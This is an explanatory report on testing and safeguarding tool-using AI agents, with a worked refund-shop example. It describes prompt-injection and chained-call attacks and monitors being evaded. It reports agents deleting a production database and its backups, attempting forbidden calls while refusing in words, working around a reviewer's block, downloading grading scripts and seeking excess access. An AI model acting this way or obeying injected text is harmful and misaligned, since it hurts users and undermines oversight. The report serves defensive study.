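Terminal-Bench gives an agent a job on a computer's command line, then runs test programs to check the result. These programs check the required changes, but they detect a side effect only if somebody wrote a test for it. In June 2026, Terminal-Bench listed GPT-5.5 at 83.4% and Claude Fable 5 at 83.1%, each with a margin of error of about two points, so the top two scores were too close to rank. R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) gives OpenAI's later figures of 88.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 91.9% for a version that uses several agents. The test's developers have since introduced Terminal-Bench 3.0 because many tasks had become too easy and the scores were too close together.

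Success is harder to recognise in tests that use a web browser. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) audited runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures and found that 15.3% of these verdicts were wrong. WebArena, which runs on copies of websites, rejected acceptable behaviour in 21.7% of its audited failures because it compared answers too strictly.

The audit also shows why evaluators should save screenshots. In one genuine failure, an agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times on a page that kept showing "No Results". A log of clicks alone wouldn't have shown that the clicks had no effect. Models can help evaluators read logs. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), two models received the transcript, the company's policy and the answer key for each failed airline run, and judged whether the agent or the test was at fault.

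### Succeeding every time

An agent that succeeds on 90% of tries succeeds on eight independent tries in a row only $0.9^8$, or 43%, of the time. Benchmarks report this figure as pass^8. They also report pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight tries succeeds, which is almost 100% for the same agent. Pass@8 suits work such as drafting a slogan, where a person can pick the best of eight drafts, but it doesn't suit issuing refunds, because a shop can't discard the wrong ones.

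If a task succeeds $c$ times in $n$ runs, the usual estimate is

$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k}$$

averaged over all tasks. With seven successes in eight runs, for example, pass^4 is 35/70, or 50%.

The 43% figure assumes that the agent has the same 90% chance of success on every task. An agent that always succeeds on nine tasks and always fails on a tenth has the same 90% average, but its pass^8 is also 90%. The shop would much prefer this agent, since the shop can identify the kind of task that fails and give it to a person.

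Measured results lie between these extremes. On the banking tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded on one try 37.4% of the time and on all four tries 20.6% of the time. If every task had been equally hard, the second figure would have been 2%. The model is evidently reliable on some tasks, but its success rate for all four tries is only a little over half its one-try rate. CAR-bench, a test for assistants in cars, uses pass^3 to measure consistency.

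Accurate agents aren't always consistent. In HAL's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which leaves out the faulty airline tasks, two agents have similar accuracy (83.1% and 80.8%) but score 0.77 and 0.65 for getting the same outcome on repeated runs. Another agent with only 32.1% accuracy scores 0.69, presumably because it repeatedly fails the same tasks. A consistency score is therefore only useful alongside a success rate.

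Some of the variation may come from the grader. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran the same model 23 times on LiveMCPBench and got scores from 57.9% to 76.8%. In that benchmark, a language model writes new grading criteria for every run and then applies them. The team's own test, Tool-Veritas, uses ordinary code to check what changed and uses a model only to judge things like the tone of a reply. Its verdicts matched the experts' in 401 of 420 cases and were too strict in the other 19, which is the better way to err for refunds.

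### Comparing action vocabularies fairly

To find out whether a decision head works better than function calls, a team should change only how the agent expresses its actions, because the harness alone can make a large difference. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPT-5.5 scored 78.2% in one harness and 83.4% in OpenAI's own. OpenAI reported 88.0%, and Anthropic measured about 81% with another harness. This spread of nearly ten points is larger than most gains researchers report for new action vocabularies.

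Both designs also have to train on the same examples, including any extra ones, each in its own format. A decision head can choose only from the available actions, so the text agent it is compared with needs a mask that limits it to valid action names. Both agents should have the same limit on total tokens per task, including tool descriptions, because an agent that is allowed to read and write more can recover from more mistakes.

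The test should include tools that neither agent saw in training. Otherwise an agent that has memorised 50 tools looks better than one that can read the description of a new tool. If training changed the model, the team should also measure the model's knowledge, mathematics and programming before and after training.

Success rates should be reported with cost and time. In June 2026, Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* listed GPT-5.5 at 73.2%, at $1.82 and 38 minutes per task. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 70.0% at $0.88 and 8 minutes per task. Dividing cost by success rate gives $2.49 per solved task for GPT-5.5 and $1.26 for Opus. Published costs should also be checked. Liu found that HAL had counted some model calls twice, which doubled the reported cost of 70 of 134 runs. The reported cost of 46 runs was correct, so the error also distorted comparisons between agents.

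Finally, the test needs enough tasks. Inspect Evals, a collection of tests from the UK AI Security Institute, gives GPT-5 a score of 58% on the airline tasks with a standard error of 7.1 points, so the 95% range runs from about 44% to 72%. Running both agents on the same tasks helps, because the team can then ignore tasks on which they agree. If only agent A succeeds on $b$ tasks and only agent B on $c$, the statistic is

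$$z = \frac{b - c}{\sqrt{b + c}}$$

and a value above about 2, or below −2, is unlikely to be chance. Suppose that out of 200 tasks, only A solves 22 and only B solves 10. Then $z$ is 2.1, so even a six-point lead is only just convincing.

### Two published comparisons

Two comparisons from earlier sections show how hard it is to meet all these conditions. Zhan and colleagues compared Dyad's decision head with actions written as text, and Patel and colleagues compared Python scripts with JSON calls.

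| Condition | Decision head or text | Scripts or JSON |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | Yes | Yes |
| Same training | Same practice tasks, but Dyad had an extra stage and a second network | No new training, but unknown earlier practice with each form |
| Same token budget | No, the length of replies and number of steps varied | No, scripts had longer instructions |
| Same harness | Mostly, apart from the software for the head | Same tasks, but different prompts and parsers |
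| Unseen tools | Four environments not used in training | Functions from a public benchmark |
| General ability | Measured before and after | Unaffected, since the models didn't change |
| Cost and delay | Delay for single decisions | Tokens |

The largest weakness in Dyad's comparison with a text agent is that only Dyad received extra training, in which its action encoder learned from GPT-5.5 examples. When Zhan and colleagues skipped this step, Dyad never caught up with the full version during the training they ran. A text agent trained on the same examples might also have done better.

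Dyad also has parts to tune that a text agent doesn't have. Changing only how the encoder combines its vectors raised the reward on practice tasks from 48 to 56. The head itself adds almost no delay. Without reasoning, a decision took 0.31 seconds with Dyad and 0.32 seconds with the same 4-billion-parameter model alone. With reasoning, Dyad took longer than the model alone, 1.35 seconds compared with 1.02, because it wrote more.

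The main unknown in the comparison of scripts and JSON is the models' training, since a model may do better with the form that was more common in its training data even if the other is the better design. Scripts used 1.5 times as many input tokens as JSON on tasks where one call depended on another.

Patel and colleagues ran some of their follow-up tests on only 31 to 52 tasks per condition and advise treating results for individual models as rough indications. With 40 tasks and a success rate of 80%, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way. The comparison also did not measure side effects, because the functions were stand-ins.

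### Simulated and live systems

A simulated shop starts every run in the same state, and a wrong refund there loses no real money. But simulations are usually easier than real life. Sierra tested customer-service voice agents, which completed 31% to 51% of tasks, depending on the provider, when the audio was clear and there were no interruptions. They completed 26% to 38% when Sierra added background noise, accents and interruptions. A written simulation can also be too easy if every customer states the order number and wants only one thing.

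Live websites are realistic but change without warning. AssistantBench tests agents on the open web, and in 21.7% of its audited failures the task no longer worked, for example because a search engine had shut down or a page required visitors to prove they were human. Agents tested months apart may therefore get different tests.

The shop can move from simulation to live use in stages. After the simulation, it can give the agent real messages and let it look up real orders, while the harness records refunds instead of issuing them. Employees handle the same messages as usual, and the evaluator compares their decisions with the agent's. This tests the agent only up to its first attempt to change something, because its later steps depend on how the payment system and the customer respond, and the agent's action never reaches them. The shop can test those later steps only by letting the agent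 issue a few real refunds under supervision.

### Answers the agent shouldn't have

A test doesn't measure whether an agent acts correctly if the agent can find the answers. HAL removed one agent's airline results in December 2025 because the examples file in the agent's prompt contained tasks from the test, according to *TAU-bench Airline*. In Mak and colleagues' office tests, shell agents found the answers themselves by downloading grading scripts.

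Answers can also get into training data when a team trains a model on records of test runs. The airline grader works out the right final state by running the reference actions on the same system the agent used, and HAL's records list those actions as the agent's own. Liu found such actions in 68% of 2,334 records. In 58 records, the agent had called no tools, but the record showed the complete correct sequence.

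Other leaks are harder to notice because they don't look like answers. If the test offers only the three tools a task needs, the agent doesn't have to find them among 200. If the test database contains a single customer with a single order, the agent can't refund the wrong order. The shop should test with its full tool list and a database of several similar customers, some of whom have two recent orders.

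The evaluator can also look for leaks by withholding information the agent needs. If the customer has two recent orders and never says which one she means, the agent should ask. An agent that refunds order 1182 on every run without asking probably got the number from somewhere it shouldn't have.

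## Limiting the harm an agent's actions can do

An agent that passes every test will still receive messages unlike any in the tests. Designers often limit it to a few typed actions, which are named functions whose arguments must fit a schema. They hope that even a badly mistaken model can then do little damage.

### What a short list rules out

A shop's agent might have three actions: looking up an order, issuing a refund and sending an email. The harness runs nothing else, whatever the model writes, so the agent can't delete the order database or install a program. This protection doesn't depend on the model's judgement, so it holds even if a customer persuades the model to try.

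Limits in code reduce the possible damage further. If the payment system caps total refunds at 2,000 euros a day, the agent can't lose more than that per day through refunds, however many mistakes it makes. Testing only estimates how often a model makes mistakes, so it can't give such a firm guarantee.

### Combined actions, open arguments and the shell

Actions that are harmless on their own can cause harm in combination. For example, an agent that can read files and send emails can send a customer's file to a stranger. The survey *From Thinker to Society* (2026) calls this compositional risk. A security team could review the 60 functions in the simulated software company described earlier one by one, but those functions allow 3,600 ordered pairs and 216,000 sequences of three. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) cites STAC, an attack that chains individually harmless calls and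 succeeded more than 90% of the time.

Dividing the actions among several agents doesn't necessarily limit the harm. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) studies how permissions held by different agents combine. If one of the shop's agents can read customer files, another can send emails and the two can exchange messages, together they can email the contents of those files, which neither could do alone.

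Open arguments, such as the body of an email, can also do harm. A call that sends a false promise or somebody's home address still fits its schema, as does a refund for the wrong order. In some of Cartagena and Teixeira's tests, GPT-5.2 wrote "[REDACTED]" in its reply but put the real social security numbers and passwords in the arguments of its calls.

A general action such as a shell command removes most of the restriction that a fixed set of actions provides, and people often grant one without meaning to. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026 nearly half of the people using its programming agent on the command line had approved some shell commands in advance. Only 5% allowed every command, but another 43% allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is almost as permissive.

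### A database deleted in nine seconds

In April 2026, a programming agent in the code editor Cursor, running on Claude Opus, deleted the live production database of a startup called PocketOS. According to Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, the agent was doing a routine task when it found a key in the company's code. It used the key to delete the database and then deleted the backups. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, also reports that the deletion took nine seconds.

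Programming agents read code and run commands all day, so neither action would have looked unusual, and a person watching the screen would hardly have had time to react. Together, the two actions caused the loss because the code contained a key that could be used to delete data. An agent that could only read and edit files might have found the key, but it couldn't have used it to delete anything directly. A key without permission to delete would also have prevented the loss, and backups that needed a different key would have survived.

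### Refusing in words and acting anyway

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. In February 2026, Cartagena and Teixeira tested whether agents built on such models refuse them too. They used six models in six simulated workplaces, including a drug company, a school and a law office. Each workplace had four or five stand-in tools. The requests asked for data the agent shouldn't retrieve, and most used known tricks for getting around refusals. Ordinary code checked whether the model attempted a forbidden call, and a text search checked whether its final reply contained a refusal.

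The table covers about 750 runs per model and prompt. The first three columns of figures give the share of runs with no forbidden calls.

| Model | Neutral prompt | Prompt with safety instructions | Prompt urging tool use | Refused in text but attempted a forbidden call, neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% | 2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% | 21% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% | 4% |
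| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% | 8% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% | 7% |

When the prompt urged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in 266 runs, but in 211 of them (79%) it had also attempted a forbidden call. For Claude, the share was 7%. Safety instructions helped every model, but across the six models there were still 219 cases of a refusal alongside an attempted forbidden call.

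Some of these cases are less serious than they sound, since a model may look up a record, notice that it is confidential and then refuse to pass it on. But if the action is a refund, refusing afterwards doesn't reverse it. Claude's high scores came largely from avoiding tools, since it made no calls in 74% of neutral runs. In runs with at least one call, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time.

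In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested five open-weight models on 384 harmful requests. They wrote each request in matched versions, one for ordinary chat and others for an agent with tools.

| Model | Refused in chat | Share of those refusals that became unsafe calls with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% |
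| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% |

Command R's low figure is misleading because the model called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests under the normal tool prompt, and every one of those calls was unsafe. Unlike the chat versions, the agent versions named specific tools, so the wording may explain part of the difference.

In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) kept the request the same and changed the context one step at a time. In conversation, Llama-3.1-8B refused 94% of harmful requests. A system prompt describing it as an agent made little difference. When the team showed it the tools but told it to answer in words, refusals fell to between 40% and 55%, depending on the system prompt. When they told it to act, refusals fell to 10%. All eight models refused less once they could see the tools,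 though the smallest overall drop was only from 94% to 78%. The figures with and without tools aren't perfectly comparable, because the team used a second model to recognise refusals in conversation but looked for actual tool calls once tools were present.

The models' internal states still indicated that the requests were harmful, but with tools present, a request had to register as considerably more harmful before the model refused. Gupta and colleagues found that restoring the internal refusal signal to its level in chat prevented between 13% and 90% of unsafe calls, depending on the model, mostly by stopping the model from calling tools at all.

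Newer commercial models refuse most harmful tasks given to them as agents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5.1, reports that Mythos refused 90.3% of malicious programming requests and 85.7% of malicious tasks on a computer screen. Anthropic didn't compare these results with refusals of the same requests in chat, so the figures don't show whether models still refuse less often as agents than in chat. A company should test whether a model refuses harmful tasks when connected to the company's own tools.

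### Instructions hidden in results

An agent can also harm an honest user if somebody else has tampered with what it reads. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file that the agent will open while working. The instructions then reach the model as an observation. In Anthropic's example, a user asks for a summary of an inbox, and hidden text in one email tells the agent to forward internal messages to an outsider.

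Reserved marker tokens prevent one version of this attack. Suppose a customer types the characters that a printed transcript uses to mark a tool result, then a false report that a refund failed. If the harness encodes the message properly, these characters become ordinary text tokens. Only the harness can insert the reserved token, so the customer can't forge a tool result. Mistral AI describes its control tokens as ones that "the user will never inject".

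The markers don't help when hostile text arrives inside a genuine result, such as an email that the email system returned and the harness correctly marked. They show the model where the text came from, but only training teaches it to ignore instructions found there. If the model follows those instructions anyway, it writes a real call with a real marker, and the parser and any mask accept it. Action tokens and decision heads have the same weakness, because the model still chooses the action from an internal state that the hostile text has influenced.

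Models have become much better at resisting known attacks. The security company Gray Swan collected about 1,800 attacks from public contests and estimates the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. That chance is 1.0% for Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives 8.5% for Astra on a very similar collection, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

A fixed collection of attacks is easier to withstand than an attacker who adapts. Gray Swan also used earlier Claude models to train an automated attacker on 40 programming scenarios, and gave it 200 attempts at each. Anthropic ran this test with and without probes, which scan tool results for suspicious instructions. All three models in the table could reason before answering.

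| Model | Fixed collection, 15 attempts | Scenarios breached by the trained attacker | The same, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% | 31 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | 27 of 40 | 11 of 40 |

With probes, 2.05% of individual attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded. If all 40 scenarios had been equally vulnerable, that rate would have led to breaches in about 39 of them instead of 18, so some tasks must be much more vulnerable than others. A company that finds those tasks can stop assigning them to the agent. The test is also harsher than most real attacks, since outsiders rarely get to practise on the exact task or try 200 times unnoticed.

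Even scores on a fixed set of attacks go out of date. The Decoder reported an attack success rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 after 15 attempts. After Gray Swan and Anthropic revised the set, adding 670 new attacks, the rate for the same model was 4.8%.

The form an agent's actions take also seems to affect how often injection attacks succeed. For Fable 5.1, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 4.1% when it operated a screen, 0.3% in programming and 0.0% with named tools. The tasks and attacks also differed, so this doesn't prove that typed actions resist injection better. But an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, showed the same pattern. VentureBeat reported that attacks on it never succeeded in a restricted programming environment, while 78.6% succeeded within 200 attempts when it operated a screen.

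A second defence is to review each action before it runs. Claude Code's auto mode does this with a separate classifier, a model trained to recognise dangerous actions. Anthropic commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to test it with 72 attack scenarios, ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models. Without auto mode, attacks succeeded an average of 0.09% of the time against Anthropic's latest models, so the models themselves provided most of the protection in this test. Attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 19.03% of the time without a reviewer and 5.83% of the time with OpenAI's equivalent reviewer. The attacks didn't adapt to any of these models, and OpenAI has since updated its reviewer.

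### Fewest permissions

Neither refusals nor defences against injection are perfect, so the shop should limit what the agent can do when they fail. Least privilege is a computer security rule that gives a program only the access its task requires. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies the rule at five levels, shown here with examples for the shop.

| Level | Limit for the refund agent |
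|---|---|
| Tool list | It has no tool for changing bank details |
| Individual call | The refund tool appears only after an order lookup |
| Arguments | It can refund only orders of the customer in the conversation |
| Data returned | The lookup leaves out card numbers |
| Delegation | A second agent that drafts its emails can't issue refunds |

Designers can't count on the model to choose the weaker of two tools. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents picked an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time. At Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, but it tried to grant full control of the account. Auto mode blocked the attempt.

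*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tries to correct this by instructing agents to prefer the weakest suitable tool and training them to treat stronger access as a last resort. Removing the stronger tool is simpler. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) regards every tool the model can see as authority it already holds, and proposes revealing risky tools only when a task needs them and the agent has permission. OpenAI offers users a blunter version called Lockdown Mode, which limits or switches off risky features such as web browsing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Introduces New Safeguards in ChatGPT to Prevent AI Prompt Injection* (2026).

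### Rules on arguments

A harness can check the arguments of each call against rules and reject dangerous calls. Gupta and colleagues wrote 20 such rules for their tests. One kind rejects a call if its approval ticket is missing or contains something like "skip_approval". Another checks for private data in text or for an unapproved recipient. Depending on the model, the rules flagged between 1.4% and 3.4% of harmless runs.

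Cartagena and Teixeira found that when the harness enforced such rules, the share of runs that leaked personal data fell by 6 to 31 percentage points with the neutral prompt. Enforcement did not seem to make the models more careful, since they attempted forbidden calls about as often as they did without enforcement. However, the experiment could have missed a change smaller than about 10 points.

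Rules work best on values that code can compare with a record, such as an amount or a customer number, and poorly on free text. A rule that blocks the word "bypass" would also stop an email about a bypass valve. Where possible, removing an argument is safer than checking it. If `send_email` takes an order number and code looks up the address, the agent can email only customers, which removes the easiest way to send a file to a stranger.

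Limiting the harm from combined actions requires rules that cover more than one call. Ji and Wu (2026) track how information flows from one tool to another and apply access rules to the flow in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*. The shop could let its agent read customer files and send emails, but block an email to one customer after the agent has read another's file. This rule would sometimes block legitimate emails, for example when two customers share an order, so a person would need to handle those cases.

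A model may also try to get around a block. OpenAI tested this by starting tasks just after a reviewer had refused an action. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, usually by retrying something very similar, and Astra never did. When the obstacle was a software access error or warning, Sol tried to get around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. The harness therefore has to block the outcome, such as any transfer above a limit, and not just one way of reaching it.

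### Labels and previews

A label can mark each tool as read-only or destructive, so that the harness lets lookups run freely but stops before a deletion. The harness should enforce the label because a model may not act on it. In Cartagena and Teixeira's tests, models called tools that were plainly described as giving access to sensitive data. The researchers propose separate schema fields for whether an action is reversible, exposes personal data or needs authorization, but they haven't tested whether models would follow them.

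Labels such as "read-only" suit narrow tools best. `orders_lookup` only ever reads data and `orders_issue_refund` always changes it, but a shell command can do either. The risk of sending an email depends on its recipient and contents.

Before a destructive action, the harness can show a preview of its effect. For a refund, it might display "Return 39.90 euros to the card used for order 1182, one broken lamp". Code should generate the preview from the shop's records, because a summary by the model could repeat the model's mistake. Anthropic now gives Claude Code's classifier a list of unsaved changes before the agent runs a command that could discard them.

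Some indirect evidence suggests that people pay more attention to a meaningful preview. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of requests to run a single action. Users evidently read the plans, though they may reject them for reasons besides safety, such as disliking the design.

### How often people approve without reading

Companies often rely on a person to approve each risky action. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a programming study without telling them what it was measuring. In each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

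| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Person rejected | 137 | 6 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both a tester and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers also rejected a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on, falling from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

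The testers weren't working on their own projects and may have cared less than an owner would. Anthropic also has an interest in showing that its classifier works. But its users approve 97% of requests in real work, which is also consistent with people approving requests without much scrutiny. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so other differences between users may explain part of the gap.

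Asking for approval less often would help only a little, since even fresh testers missed most of the dangerous commands. The request also has to be easy to judge, which favours refund calls over shell commands, although Anthropic's study didn't compare the two. The shop could approve small refunds automatically and send a person only the large or uncertain ones, with the preview next to the customer's message.

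The model can also learn when to request approval. OpenAI tested its models in simulated office programs with ambiguous instructions, then gave them a policy listing actions that need the user's consent. The policy cut unauthorized transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 6.8% to 4.3% for Astra. Some unauthorized transactions remained, which is a reason for the harness itself to require approval of large payments.

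### Undo and logs

A company can't assume it can restore what an agent destroys. At PocketOS, the agent deleted the backups too. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) describes a July case in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test copy, and the backups recovered only part of the data. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reports a similar loss on a production server.

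Restoring a backup can undo some actions, so the agent's credentials should give no access to backups, and somebody should practise restoring them. Other actions can't be undone and need a delay instead. The harness can hold each email for ten minutes before sending it, and a shop can collect refunds and pay them out each evening. The delay helps only if a person or program checks the queue in the meantime.

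Logs let the shop find harm that the other safeguards missed. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* recommends recording tool calls, authorization decisions, the resources an agent used and unusual sequences of privileged actions. The sequences matter because a lookup and an email may each look harmless in the log even when together they cause harm.

A log should record the calls an agent attempts as well as its replies. In the 211 runs where GPT-5.2 refused and also attempted a forbidden call, a monitor that read only the final replies would have recorded safe refusals. Logging alone doesn't prevent harm, and the models' behaviour didn't measurably change when Cartagena and Teixeira recorded violations without intervening. Somebody has to read the log, or a program has to raise an alarm, soon enough to limit the damage.

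### What the log leaves out

Typed actions make an agent's logs easy to check. A program can add up every refund from a month of calls, find those above 100 euros and compare each with its order. A decision head can also record the probabilities of the options that weren't chosen, so an auditor can find every refund where handing the case to a person was almost as probable.

The log shows what the agent did, but often not why. A text agent that reasons before acting may write that it is issuing a refund because the customer reported a broken lamp, or because it read an instruction in an email to send money. An agent with only a decision head gives the shop the same output in both cases, `issue_refund` with a probability of 0.88.

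An agent's written reasoning can reveal problems before they do harm. Cartagena and Teixeira used a keyword search to classify runs in which models attempted forbidden calls. In 222 of Claude's 254 such runs, it recognised a risk in its reasoning and then went ahead anyway. In one of these runs, Claude identified an attempt to manipulate it and resolved not to take part, but then requested four secret keys, reasoning that the access controls would stop it if necessary. A monitor reading that reasoning could have raised an alarm before the first request.

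An agent's written reasoning may leave out what determined its choice of action. Cartagena and Teixeira cite a study by Chen and colleagues in which models that used a hint mentioned it less than 20% of the time. Recent models may be even harder to monitor by reading their reasoning. OpenAI found Astra better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the best models it has tested at controlling its reasoning, and treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

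A model with a decision head can still reason in text first, as Dyad can, though this slows the decision. Without that text, an auditor can learn something about a disputed refund by running the decision again with one fact changed. If the probability of `issue_refund` stays at 0.88 after the auditor deletes the customer's complaint about the broken lamp, the complaint wasn't the reason for the refund.
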